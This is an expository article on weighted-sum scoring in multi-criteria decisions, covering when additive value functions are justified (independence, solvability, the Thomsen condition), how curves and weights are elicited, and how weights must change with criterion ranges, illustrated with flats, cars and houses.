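# Linear Weighting of Criteria in Multi-Attribute Decisions: When It Is Adequate and What Can Replace It

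## What it means to score, weight and add

Linear weighting is a procedure for choosing among options that differ in several respects. A criterion is any respect in which someone compares the options, such as rent or noise. Many authors call it an "attribute". The person deciding scores every option on each criterion, multiplies each score by that criterion's fixed weight and adds up the products. The option with the largest total ranks first. The procedure belongs to decision analysis, the study of how to break a hard choice into parts and reason about them. It is also called the weighted sum, weighted average, linear additive model, weighted factor model, or scoring and weighting.

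The arithmetic is simple, but what the numbers mean is less so. Morton (2017) explains this in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, a textbook chapter on the method, by comparing scores with probabilities. Probabilities are ultimately based on counting, since half of the events that a good forecaster rates at 50 per cent happen. Scores are based only on preferring one thing to another, and turning a preference into a number takes some work.

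### Where people use it

Public purchasing is a clear example. The World Bank lends to governments for development projects, and the governments hire firms to build roads or supply equipment. Under *Evaluating Bids and Proposals* (2025), the bank's guidance for borrowers, they must score bids on quality as well as price in international procurements that use the bank's standard documents and are advertised on or after 1 March 2025. Pharmaceuticals, vaccines, commodities and anything else the bank's chief procurement officer clears are exempt.

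According to the World Bank's *Rated Criteria* page, bidders submit a technical envelope and a price envelope. Evaluators open the technical envelope first and score it on weighted criteria such as methodology, risk management and key personnel. They then open and score the price envelopes of the bidders whose technical bids meet the requirements. The contract goes to the bidder with the highest combined score, which the World Bank's *How to Implement Rated Criteria Briefing* describes as the weighted technical score plus the weighted financial cost score. The technical score is itself a weighted sum, so the combined score is still a weighted sum of the individual criteria. For example, if the technical score carries 0.4 of the total weight and risk management carries half of the technical weight, risk management carries 0.2 of the total.

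The method has many other users. In the UK, a public body that sets more than one award criterion must, under the *Procurement Act 2023*, indicate the criteria's relative importance, and it may do so with percentage weights. Charities use the method to rank projects. *Weighted Factor Model*, by the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, describes using it at three stages of the research that picked the organisation's ideas in 2019 and 2020. Employers add up job candidates' interview marks, and the EA Forum's *Weighted factor models* entry suggests comparing job openings on salary, impact and personal growth. Indices that rank countries on competitiveness or sustainability also use the method. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) describes their standard procedure as rescaling each variable to run from zero to one, attaching weights that add up to one,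 and summing the results.

### Three flats

For example, a renter choosing among three flats cares about price, commute and quiet. The renter scores each flat from 0 to 10 on each criterion. Higher is always better, so a 9 on price means a cheap flat. Price and commute each get a weight of 0.4, and quiet gets 0.2.

| Flat | Price (weight 0.4) | Commute (weight 0.4) | Quiet (weight 0.2) | Weighted sum |
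|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 7.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5.8 |

For flat A the calculation is 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.6 + 3.6 + 0.2 = 7.4. In general, for an option a with scores s₁(a), s₂(a) and so on up to sₙ(a), and weights w₁ to wₙ, the weighted sum is

V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a).

By convention the weights are positive and add up to 1, which keeps the total on the same 0 to 10 scale as the scores.

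Flat A wins comfortably, while B and C are nearly level. One more point for C on commute would add 0.4 to its total and lift it past B, to 6.2. The gaps between totals are meaningful but their ratios are not, so we can't say that A is 23 per cent better than B. If the renter had scored everything from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, the totals would be 17.4, 16.0 and 15.8, with the same gaps but different ratios. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written by the Government Analysis Function for UK officials, warns against looking at a bar chart of totals and concluding that one option has twice the benefit of another.

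### Preference, dominance and compensation

The totals are supposed to reflect what the renter prefers, so it helps to define preference without numbers. Bouyssou's lecture slides on the classical theory, *Decisions with multiple attributes*, start from a single relation between options, "at least as good as". A person prefers A to B when A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, and is indifferent between them when each is at least as good as the other.

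A value function assigns a number to every option so that preferred options get higher numbers and options the person is indifferent between get equal ones. A weighted sum may or may not meet this definition. If the renter still prefers flat B to flat A after careful thought, the sum in the table is not the renter's value function, however sensible each score seemed when the renter wrote it down.

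Comparing two options requires no weights when one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Morton illustrates this with a choice among five houses. Two have the same price, distance from the centre and floor area, but only one has any character, so it dominates the other. The three flats are all undominated. A is better than B on price and commute but worse on quiet, C is better than B on price and quiet but worse on commute, and A and C are each better than the other on at least one criterion. B would dominate a fourth flat, D, with scores (5, 6, 6), because the two differ only on price and B is better there. D's weighted sum is 5.6, below B's 6.0, and it would be lower than B's under any positive weights.

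For a single choice, discarding dominated options requires almost no assumptions except that the list of criteria is complete. In a worked case in the Government Analysis Function guide, two of six options are dominated, but dropping them would be premature because cost is not among the criteria and a worse option may be cheaper. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), an older manual for officials, similarly advises asking, before discarding a dominated option, whether it has some advantage that no criterion captures. Dominance also settles few real choices. In most pairs of options worth arguing about, as with A and B, each is better on some criterion, so choosing between them requires a view of how much a lead on one criterion is worth in terms of another.

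A weighted sum allows compensation, which means that a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Flat A scores 5 points lower than B on quiet, which puts it 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 behind in the total. It scores 3 points higher on both price and commute, which puts it 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 ahead, so A leads by 1.4. Even if A scored 0 on quiet and B scored 10, A would still lead by 7.2 to 6.8. With these weights and these scores for price and commute, no difference in noise could put B ahead. Some renters will find that reasonable, and others will suspect that something is wrong. The problem could be in the weights, the scores or the decision to add them.

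### Raw scores and curved values

The weighted sum adds 0.2 when the score for quiet rises from 1 to 2, and the same 0.2 when it rises from 8 to 9. The table does not show whether the two steps are worth the same to the renter. Many people would say that going from unbearable to merely bad matters far more than going from very quiet to nearly silent.

An additive value function makes room for this. It still adds up one term per criterion, but each term may be a curved function of the score:

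V(a) = w₁v₁(s₁(a)) + w₂v₂(s₂(a)) + … + wₙvₙ(sₙ(a)).

Here v₁ turns a score on the first criterion into the value the person attaches to it, v₂ does the same for the second, and so on. The weighted sum of raw scores is the special case in which all these functions are straight lines. Dias, Silva and Alçada-Almeida, in *Multi-criteria Environmental Performance Assessment with an Additive Model*, draw the typical shapes. On a straight line, equal increases in score add equal value. As the score rises, each further increase adds less value on a curve that flattens out and more on one that steepens. On an S-shaped curve, increases near some target add most of the value.

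The flattening curve seems to be the most common. In the Government Analysis Function guide's fictional example of a crisis call centre, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points on a 100-point value scale, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds about 10. For Morton's house buyer, cutting the price from £220,000 to £180,000 is worth 50 points, but the next 50 points require a further cut of £60,000, to £120,000.

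Those figures come from a procedure that Morton calls the bisection method. The analyst asks for the price at which the improvement from the worst price is worth as much as the remaining improvement to the best one, and gives that price a value of 50. The analyst then splits each half in the same way until the curve is detailed enough. The procedure relies on strength of preference, the idea that a person can compare the sizes of two improvements as well as say which of two options is better. Morton concedes that people's choices do not reveal strength of preference, though most people find the notion natural enough. By contrast, rescaling a variable to run from zero to one, as the makers of indices do, changes only the units and leaves a straight line straight.

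The curve can change the decision. Suppose the renter hates bad scores on anything and barely notices improvements beyond a 6. The curve still runs from 0 to 10, and the weights stay at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but a score of 1 has a value of 2, a 3 has a value of 6, and a 6 has a value of 9. After that the curve rises slowly, to 9.4 for a 7, 9.7 for an 8 and 9.9 for a 9.

| Flat | Weighted sum of raw scores | Additive value function with the curve |
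|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 8.3 |
| B | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| C | 5.8 | 8.2 |

Flat B, which was mediocre at everything, is now first. The renter has the same weights and the same flats, and still adds.

The two formulas are easy to confuse because "score" can mean either kind of number, and both kinds look the same in a spreadsheet. If the renter had produced the 0 to 10 figures by bisection, or by judging how large one improvement feels as a fraction of another, the figures would already include the curve, and their weighted sum would be an additive value function. If the figures are travel minutes rescaled to run from 0 to 10, or quick impressions, they include no curve unless someone adds one.

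### Five premises

The conclusion of the argument for choosing by weighted sum is that the option with the largest sum is the one the person prefers, all things considered. The argument needs five premises and a few technical conditions.

1. The person can rank all the options consistently. Of any two flats, at least one is at least as good as the other, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
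2. Preferences on some criteria do not depend on the others. How much rent the renter would give up for a shorter commute is the same in a quiet flat as in a noisy one. Decision analysts call this preferential independence.
3. Enough of one criterion makes up for any loss on another. No level of noise is so bad that a sufficiently low rent could not offset it. A 0 to 10 scale may run out before the offset is complete, but the premise concerns the renter's preferences and not the length of the scale.
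4. Value is proportional to score. Each extra point on a criterion is worth the same, wherever on the scale it falls.
5. Weights express exchange rates. An exchange rate is how much of one criterion a person would give up for a unit of another, so weights of 0.4 and 0.2 commit the renter to swapping one point of price for two points of quiet.

People who complain about weighted sums often don't distinguish between these premises. A renter who says that noise gets disproportionately worse towards the bottom of the scale is rejecting only the fourth premise, and can still add the scores after replacing the straight-line score for quiet with a curved one. A renter who would pay a lot for a short commute to a quiet flat, where evenings at home are worth having, but very little for a short commute to a noisy one is rejecting independence, and curving the score for any single criterion won't help.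 A renter who would not live beside a motorway at any rent is rejecting compensation, because they refuse to trade noise against money whatever the weights. Each premise is examined separately below, beginning with consistent ranking and independence.

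## When preferences can be represented by a sum

The main justification for adding comes from two of the five premises, consistent ranking and independence. In 1960 the economist Gerard Debreu proved that if a person's preferences meet both, along with some technical conditions, an additive value function reproduces them exactly. Neither premise involves numbers or addition, but anyone who objects to an additive function has to reject one of the conditions, usually independence.

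### Independence for one criterion and for every group

Quiet is preferentially independent of the other criteria if the renter ranks noise levels in the same order whatever the rent and commute. If two flats differ only in noise and the renter finds the first at least as good as the second, the renter must also find it at least as good at every other rent and commute the two flats could share. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015), in *Modelling Preferences*, call preferences weakly independent when this holds for each criterion on its own.

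Anyone who always prefers lower rent, a shorter commute and less noise satisfies weak independence. If their preferences also rank options consistently and meet a technical condition, such as varying continuously, they can be represented by a value function that combines one number per criterion and rises with each of them. That function could be a sum, a product or some other form. Discarding dominated options also relies on weak independence, because it makes sense only if a better score on one criterion is an improvement whatever the other scores are.

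The definition extends to groups. Price and commute, as a pair, are independent of quiet if the renter ranks combinations of price and commute in the same order in quiet flats as in noisy ones. Preferences are strongly independent, or simply independent, when this holds for every group of criteria. Bouyssou's lecture slides include an example, a choice among four jobs, that passes the test for single criteria and fails it for a pair:

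| | Job a | Job b | Job c | Job d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nights at home | 75% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Appeal of the city | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Salary increase | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A person could reasonably prefer a to b but d to c. Perhaps the raise would pay for weekends away, so living somewhere dull matters less. This person always wants more nights at home, a nicer city and more money, so each criterion is independent on its own. But how they trade nights at home against the city depends on the salary.

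No additive value function fits these preferences. Jobs a and b have the same salary, so the salary term appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Preferring a to b then means that

v₁(75) + v₂(10) > v₁(100) + v₂(2),

where v₁ is the value of nights at home and v₂ the value of the city. The salary term also cancels between c and d, and preferring d to c requires the opposite inequality. The same cancellation works for any group of criteria in any sum, so everyone whose preferences fit a sum has independent preferences. With only two criteria, the distinction between single criteria and groups disappears, because the only groups smaller than the whole set are the single criteria.

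### The theorem for three or more criteria

Deriving the sum from independence is harder. Suppose at least three criteria matter, meaning that a change in each one sometimes affects the person's preferences. Then an additive value function exists if four conditions hold.

1. Consistent ranking. The person can compare any two options, and the comparisons never run in a circle.
2. Independence, for every group of criteria.
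3. Solvability. If a flat is better than some target flat at a low rent and worse than it at a high rent, there is a rent in between at which the two are exactly as good as each other.
4. The Archimedean condition. If the person marks off steps of equal value along a criterion, a finite number of steps covers the distance between any two levels.

The fourth condition is named after the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which is that enough small lengths laid end to end exceed any large one. Bouyssou roughly interprets the condition as meaning that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. A renter violates it if they consider a motorway outside the window worse than any number of rent increases.

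Any preferences that can be represented by a sum must satisfy consistent ranking, independence and the Archimedean condition. Solvability is assumed to make the proof work, and many preferences that fit a sum lack it. It is also awkward in practice, because rent can take almost any value but the number of bedrooms cannot. In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu (2013, first published in 1960) assumed instead that preferences vary continuously. Duncan Luce and John Tukey introduced the approach based on solvability in 1964, and David Krantz and colleagues developed it in a 1971 book. Wakker (1988) argued in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* that the solvability approach is better than the one based on continuity.

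Gonzales (2013), in *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, proved that only three criteria have to be solvable, under a stricter form of solvability in which a change on one of the three can offset any change elsewhere. Gonzales has medical decisions in mind, where money and length of life vary smoothly but states of health do not. The theorem doesn't apply if every criterion has only a few levels. Sufficient conditions exist for that case, but Bouyssou and colleagues omit them as complex and "not very insightful".

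The theorem also concerns every combination of levels, including flats that no landlord offers. Bouyssou and colleagues concede that this may force people to compare options that seem artificial, but defend the assumption as long as each criterion stays within a realistic range. The theorem establishes only that the totals rank the options correctly. Using the gaps between totals to measure how strongly the person prefers one option to another requires a further assumption, which some applied papers leave out, according to *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022).

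### Standard sequences

The proof of the theorem also gives a method for finding the value functions, modeled on the measurement of length. Just as someone can measure a table by laying copies of a short rod end to end and counting them, a person can use a fixed interval on one criterion as the unit for measuring another.

Bouyssou and colleagues illustrate this with Thierry, a student who loves sports cars and has little money. He is comparing fourteen cars on cost, acceleration, pick-up, brakes and roadholding. Cost ranges from €13,000 to €21,000, and acceleration from 28 to 31 seconds, with lower times better. The analyst uses the interval from €16,500 to €17,500 as the measuring rod.

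The first question concerns two imaginary cars that are identical on pick-up, brakes and roadholding. One costs €16,500 and accelerates in 29.5 seconds. The other costs €17,500. How fast must it be for Thierry to be indifferent between them? He answers 29.2 seconds. If his preferences fit a sum, the terms for the three shared criteria cancel, which leaves

v(29.2 s) − v(29.5 s) = v(€16,500) − v(€17,500).

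So the improvement from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds is worth exactly one rod. The analyst then starts again from 29.2 seconds, with the same two prices, and Thierry answers 28.9. Continuing in this way, and asking similar questions about slower cars, produces a standard sequence, a series of levels that are equally spaced in value. Counting from the slowest car, it looks like this:

| Seconds | 31 | 30 | 29.5 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 28.1 |
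|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in rods | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Thierry would pay €1,000 to cut acceleration time from 31 to 30 seconds, and the same to cut it from 28.9 to 28.7. A weighted sum of raw seconds would value the first improvement five times as much as the second. His preferences may well fit a sum, but its terms would be nonlinear functions of the criteria. The function for acceleration was derived from his answers without asking him how important acceleration is.

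The analyst measures pick-up, brakes and roadholding against the same €1,000 price difference. Cost can't be measured against itself, so the analyst uses the improvement from 29.5 to 29.2 seconds, which Thierry has already matched to €1,000. The analyst asks what price would make a car that takes 29.5 seconds as good as one that costs €16,500 and takes 29.2. The answer is below €16,500 and becomes the starting point for the next question. The resulting curve shows that Thierry will pay more for a given improvement when the car is cheap than when it is expensive, which is plausible for a student who can spend up to about €17,500. All five curves use the same unit, so a car's values on them can be added to give its total. The zero of each curve is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the curves can only be rescaled together, by the same factor.

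Independence keeps the method from giving contradictory results. Suppose one step on acceleration and one step on brakes are each worth the rod, the cost difference between €16,500 and €17,500. Then Thierry finds a car at €16,500 exactly as good as one at €17,500 with one more step of acceleration, and exactly as good as one at €17,500 with one more step of braking. Because his ranking is consistent, he is indifferent between the two €17,500 cars, so he will swap a step of acceleration for a step of braking. The trade between cost and acceleration doesn't depend on the brakes, and the trade between cost and brakes doesn't depend on the acceleration, so the swap works at every point along both sequences. Adding up the steps therefore gives the right ranking.

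### The extra condition for two criteria

The argument about the two more expensive cars needs a third criterion, cost, as a common measuring rod. With only two criteria there is no such rod and independence is no longer enough, so the theorem for that case adds the Thomsen condition. Debreu credits the geometry behind the condition to G. Thomsen.

The condition concerns three pairs of options, each with two scores. If (x₁, x₂) ties with (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) ties with (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) must tie with (z₁, y₂). Any additive value function obeys it. The first tie means that

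v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) = v₁(y₁) + v₂(y₂),

and the second that

v₁(y₁) + v₂(z₂) = v₁(z₁) + v₂(x₂).

Adding the equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves v₁(x₁) + v₂(z₂) = v₁(z₁) + v₂(y₂), which is the third tie.

Gonzales uses the value function V = x + y + min(x, y) to show that independence alone doesn't guarantee this. The function is a sum with a bonus for balance, since the lower of the two scores counts twice. It rises whenever either score rises, so each criterion is independent of the other. But consider these options:

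- (1, 4) ties with (6, 0), because 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 and 6 + 0 + 0 = 6.
- (6, 1) ties with (2, 4), because 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 and 2 + 4 + 2 = 8.
- (1, 1) should therefore tie with (2, 0), but 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 0 + 0 = 2.

No choice of curves fixes this, because curving changes the numbers that go into the sum, and these ties are incompatible with any sum. An analyst who asked about one criterion at a time would see nothing unusual in this person's preferences.

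The problem is easier to detect with a third criterion. Suppose the value function is x + y + min(x, y) + z, where z might be money. Raising x from 1 to 2 is worth one unit of z when y is 0, and two units when y is 4. The trade-off between x and z therefore depends on y, so x and z are not jointly independent of y, which is enough to rule out a sum. The section on interacting criteria covers models that allow for bonuses like min(x, y).

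### Preferences that fail the test

In a textbook example of preferences that a sum cannot represent, someone prefers white wine with fish and red wine with beef. Their ranking of wines reverses with the main course, so no single value function for wine can express it. Even weak independence fails here, and Bouyssou considers it nearly hopeless to proceed without at least something close to weak independence.

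For Morton's house buyer, the value of extra space depends on the price. If the house is cheap, the buyer can afford to fill the space with parties. If it is expensive, the buyer has no money left for entertaining, and the space only adds cleaning. Points for floor area that don't depend on price would therefore be wrong for this buyer at one end of the price range or the other.

Judging options by their worst score is a more serious case because people use this simple rule on purpose. Bouyssou and colleagues give an example from scheduling. A planner rates each timetable from 0 to 1 on how well it meets each constraint, such as the ideal gap between two tasks, and then ranks timetables by their lowest rating. With two constraints, (0.6, 0.5) is worse than (0.6, 0.7), since the lowest ratings are 0.5 and 0.6. If the first rating falls to 0.3 in both timetables, both have a lowest rating of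 0.3 and they tie. Under independence, this change should not have affected the ranking, because the two timetables have the same first rating in each comparison.

This failure is milder than the one in the wine example, because the preference becomes a tie instead of reversing. A planner can remove it by breaking ties on the second-lowest rating, then the third-lowest, and so on. Under that rule (0.3, 0.7) beats (0.3, 0.5), and the preferences are independent. If the scores are whole numbers, a sum can reproduce the rule. With three criteria, giving a score of s the value −(1/4)ˢ works. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 then have values of −1, −1/4 and −1/16, so a single 1 lowers the sum more than three 2s do. On a continuous scale, no value function, additive or not, can reproduce the rule. Solvability fails, because adjusting one score almost never produces an exact tie. So a sum may represent the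 preferences of a planner who says only the worst score counts, provided that the scale is coarse and the second-worst score matters when the worst ones are equal.

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate. G. E. Moore argued in 1903, in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that the value of a whole need bear no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that consciousness of a beautiful object is very good, though the object has little value without an observer and consciousness as such often has little value. Shelly Kagan's "The Additive Fallacy" (1988) made a similar point against a common style of argument. James Rachels had compared a man who drowns his young cousin with one who finds his cousin drowning and lets him die. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.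 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts, Kagan objected that the inference works only if each factor adds a fixed amount to the moral status of an act. Killing might seem far worse in another pair of cases that differ only in whether the agent kills or lets die, and it isn't clear why the factors should add rather than, for example, multiply. In decision analysts' terms, Rachels tested one factor with the others held at one level and assumed independence at their other levels.

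### Choosing different criteria

Many decision analysts attribute such cases to a poor choice of criteria. According to Bouyssou and colleagues, Ralph Keeney, Bernard Roy, and Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards have all argued that this is almost always the cause when independence fails. Keeney's *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives* (1981) proposes finding out why the preferences depend on each other, and then splitting the criteria into components or replacing them with others that depend on each other less.

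The renter who would pay a lot for a short commute to a quiet flat, but little for a short commute to a noisy one, is a good candidate for this treatment. Why does the renter want a short commute? To have evenings at home. Why quiet? To enjoy them. Both are means to the same end, and Keeney, according to Bouyssou's slides, separates such means from the fundamental objectives they serve. Suppose a short commute leaves four free hours in the evening and a long one leaves three, and that noise spoils three hours in every four. The new criterion is restful hours per evening:

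| | Short commute | Long commute |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet flat | 4 | 3 |
| Noisy flat | 1 | 0.75 |

The shorter commute now adds a full restful hour in the quiet flat and a quarter of an hour in the noisy one, as the renter felt it should. The analyst can score flats on rent and restful hours, apply a curve to each score if necessary, and add the results. Commute and noise still multiply each other, but within a single criterion, where the renter can think about the result directly. The same method works for the meal, if the diner scores how well the wine goes with the food. It also works on options. Morton can't value coffee without knowing whether there will be milk, and so treats coffee with milk as one option.

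Philosophers have tried the remedy too. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses an example by Graham Oddie, based on Kant, in which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Virtue and happiness are therefore not independent, so their values can't be added. Oddie replaces happiness with desert, which is present when virtuous people are happy or vicious people are unhappy. Adding the values of virtue and desert then gives the Kantian order. If virtue is worth 4 and desert 2, a happy virtuous person scores 6, an unhappy virtuous person 4, an unhappy vicious person 2 and a happy vicious person 0.

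Oddie also found a case where the remedy doesn't work. Suppose only the combination of virtue and happiness is good, and the other three combinations are equally worthless. Then no pair of yes-or-no factors gives the right totals. If the three worthless combinations have equal sums, changing either factor makes no difference, so the fourth combination must have the same sum. Many practical requirements are like this, such as needing both a lock and its key. The analyst can merge the two factors into one, but a single factor leaves nothing to sum.

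Merging criteria has a drawback even when it succeeds. If light, neighbours and kitchen size also affect the renter's evenings, "restful hours" ends up covering most of the list, and scoring it becomes almost as hard as choosing a flat without any method. For the planner who looks only at the worst score, every criterion depends on every other, so merging would continue until one criterion remained. No one could refute an analyst willing to go that far. Similarly, Brown proves that whatever values someone assigns to complete situations, one can work backwards and assign values to their parts that add up correctly. In the Kantian example, one of those parts is being either virtuous or unhappy, which hardly anyone could score on its own. A sum is informative only if the criteria mean something to the person before they are added.

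Sometimes nobody is free to choose the criteria. Bouyssou contrasts a decision analyst, who can examine a client's objectives carefully, with a recommendation system, which has to use whatever attributes are available and can ask the user very little. The analysts' reply is sound advice when a client has time to talk, but it doesn't help someone programming such a system. If a traveller cares more about hotel quality on a beach holiday than on a sightseeing tour, a system that recommends holidays needs a formula that allows for this dependence.

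### Questions that test independence

An analyst can begin with one criterion at a time, asking whether the renter prefers the quieter of two flats when both are expensive, when both are cheap, and when both are an hour from work. If the renter says "it depends", they will usually name the criterion it depends on, and the restructuring should start with that criterion.

The analyst needs to ask each trade-off question twice, changing one other criterion in between, to test whether the trade-off is independent of that criterion. Suppose a renter would pay £150 more a month for a noisy flat if its commute were 30 minutes instead of 50. The analyst then asks the same question about a quiet flat that is otherwise identical. An answer near £150 supports independence, and £300 counts against it. The same check applies to Thierry, whose standard sequence came from imaginary cars with middling brakes.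 If he would pay €1,000 for three tenths of a second in a car that stops well, but not in one that doesn't, the sequence is valid only for cars with middling brakes like those.

Checking every group this way would be tedious, because ten criteria form 1,022 groups, not counting the full set. The economist Terence Gorman showed in 1968 that, under mild technical conditions, it is enough to check the pairs made up of money and one other criterion. If each of these pairs is independent of the remaining criteria, every group is independent. With ten criteria, that means checking nine pairs.

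Some methods rely on independence without testing it. In the even swaps method, which Bouyssou demonstrates on a choice of office, the decision maker adjusts the options until they are equal on one criterion and then removes that criterion. One office is a 20-minute commute away and close to 70 per cent of the clients. The decision maker would accept 25 minutes if the office were close to 78 per cent. Once all the offices are adjusted to 25 minutes, the commute can be removed, but only if later trades, such as rent against floor space, would be the same at any other commute.

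An analyst can also test a whole ranking at once. The client ranks a few options that they know well, and a computer looks for an additive value function that gives the same order. If none exists, the criteria may be dependent, the curves may be too crude, or the client might revise the ranking on reflection. If one exists, infinitely many do, so a match on a short list is weak evidence that the preferences are independent.

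To answer any of these questions, people must judge when two things are exactly equally good, often with hypothetical options. Their answers will vary, and in a standard sequence an early error carries over into every later step. Bouyssou and colleagues report that analysts seldom build full standard sequences and prefer quicker methods, such as rating levels directly or finding the halfway point by bisection. Those methods estimate the curve for one criterion without involving the others, so analysts who use them have to check independence separately.

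## What the weights mean

Because weights are exchange rates, a renter who gives price and commute equal weights, as in the example of the three flats, would give up one point of price for one point of commute. How much money and time that represents depends on how the criteria are scored. Suppose the price score falls in a straight line from 10 at £1,000 a month to 0 at £1,500, and the commute score falls in the same way from 10 at 20 minutes to 0 at 70 minutes. A point of price is then £50 a month and a point of commute is 5 minutes, so equal weights mean that the renter would pay an extra £50 a month to cut 5 minutes from the journey, or £10 a month for each minute.

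The question "How important is price?" has no answer until someone gives the range of prices. Price matters a great deal in a choice between options costing £1,000 and £3,000, and hardly at all between options costing £1,000 and £1,005. Morton calls the question of whether saving money or saving lives is more important ill-formed. People can, however, say how much to pay for a safety feature that will save a given number of lives on average.

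Weights are needed only because each criterion has its own scale, which Morton compares to pricing options in different currencies. Standard sequences express every curve in the same unit, so there are no weights to set. Most analysts instead use quicker methods and score each criterion separately, from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100.

### When the range doubles

The renter is now comparing two equally quiet flats. Flat E costs £1,200 a month and is 50 minutes from work, and flat F costs £1,350 and is 40 minutes away. At £10 a minute, F's shorter commute is worth £100, but F costs £150 more, so the renter prefers E. The scores also favour E, which gets 6 for price and 4 for commute, while F gets 3 and 6.

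Then a landlord advertises a third flat at £2,000, and the renter stretches the price scale so that £2,000 scores 0. A point of price is now £100, and the price scores of E and F rise to 8 and 6.5. Quiet adds the same amount to both flats, so these totals leave it out:

| Price scale | Price weight | Commute weight | Flat E | Flat F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 to £1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
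| £1,000 to £2,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| £1,000 to £2,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

With the old weights, F moves ahead, although the renter's opinion of the two flats hasn't changed. The weights now imply paying £100 for 5 minutes, or £20 a minute. To get back to £10 a minute, the renter has to double the weight on price relative to the other two. This gives weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, or 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 after dividing by their sum.

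Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derive the general rule. If the range of a criterion with weight w grows by a factor T, its new weight should be

Tw / (Tw + 1 − w),

and each of the other weights should shrink to its old value divided by the same denominator. If the value function is curved, T is the number of points that a fixed difference, such as £1,200 to £1,300, was worth on the old scale divided by the number it is worth on the new one.

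The weight a criterion needs also depends on its units. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues point out in *Evaluation and Decision Models* that, in a sum of raw figures, the weight on acceleration time must be 60 times larger if the times are in minutes instead of seconds.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a way of setting weights that builds the range into the question. A swing is a move from the worst level of a criterion to the best. Morton's house buyer, who is choosing among five houses, goes through these steps:

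1. List the worst and best levels on each criterion. Here they are £220,000 and £120,000 for cost, zone C and zone A for closeness to the city centre, 500 and 700 square feet for size, and "no" and "yes" for character.
2. Imagine a house with the worst level on everything. A fairy godmother offers to improve it, but she doesn't know how many wishes she can grant. Which swing does the buyer want first, and which next? The buyer picks cost, then closeness, size and character.
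3. Give the first swing a weight of 1 and judge the others as fractions of it. The buyer likes the move from zone C to zone A 0.85 times as much as the £100,000 price cut, the extra 200 square feet 0.5 times as much, and character 0.3 times as much.
4. Divide by the sum, 2.65, to get weights of 0.38, 0.32, 0.19 and 0.11.

With these weights, a house in the middle zone with character, 600 square feet and a price of £180,000 scores 65 out of 100. The next best house scores 56.

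The buyer can check the weights with trade-offs. Suppose one house costs £120,000 and has 500 square feet, and another costs £220,000 and has 700, but they are otherwise the same. The buyer prefers the cheaper house because the difference in cost matters more to them than the difference in size. The analyst then raises the price of the smaller house until the buyer is indifferent, which happens at £180,000. On the buyer's value function for cost, £180,000 scores 50 points and £220,000 scores 0, so the full swing in size is worth 50 points of cost. Size should have a weight of 0.5, which matches the earlier answer.

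The resulting weights can look wrong to people who expect them to measure importance. Safety, for example, may have a low weight because all the options are about equally safe. Morton suggests speaking of the weight of a swing instead of the weight of a criterion.

### Experiments on changing ranges

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people adjust a criterion's weight when its range changes. They taught 24 students a simple rating method, in which the least important criterion gets a weight of 10 and the others get multiples of that, and told them to take ranges into account. The students weighted criteria for choosing an apartment and for siting a natural gas plant, then weighted them again after the range of one criterion had widened or narrowed. Four students couldn't follow the instructions, which left 20 students and 40 revised weights. Only 19 of the 40 moved in the right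 direction, and one was correct.

The researchers then tried a much simpler problem, in which three cars differed in fuel economy and vehicle weight, and fuel economy counted twice as much. They asked students whether the criteria's weights should change if every car's miles per gallon doubled, which would double the range of fuel economy across the cars. The ratio should change from 2:1 to 4:1, giving weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Of the 34 students who got this question, 24 said that the weights should stay the same, and five gave the right answer. A second group did no better with a version that told them to change the weights, but its wording seems to have confused them.

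Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people treat importance as a stable property of a criterion. Someone who thinks money is always the main consideration may already have a plausible range of prices in mind, and sees no reason to revise that judgement when another option turns up.

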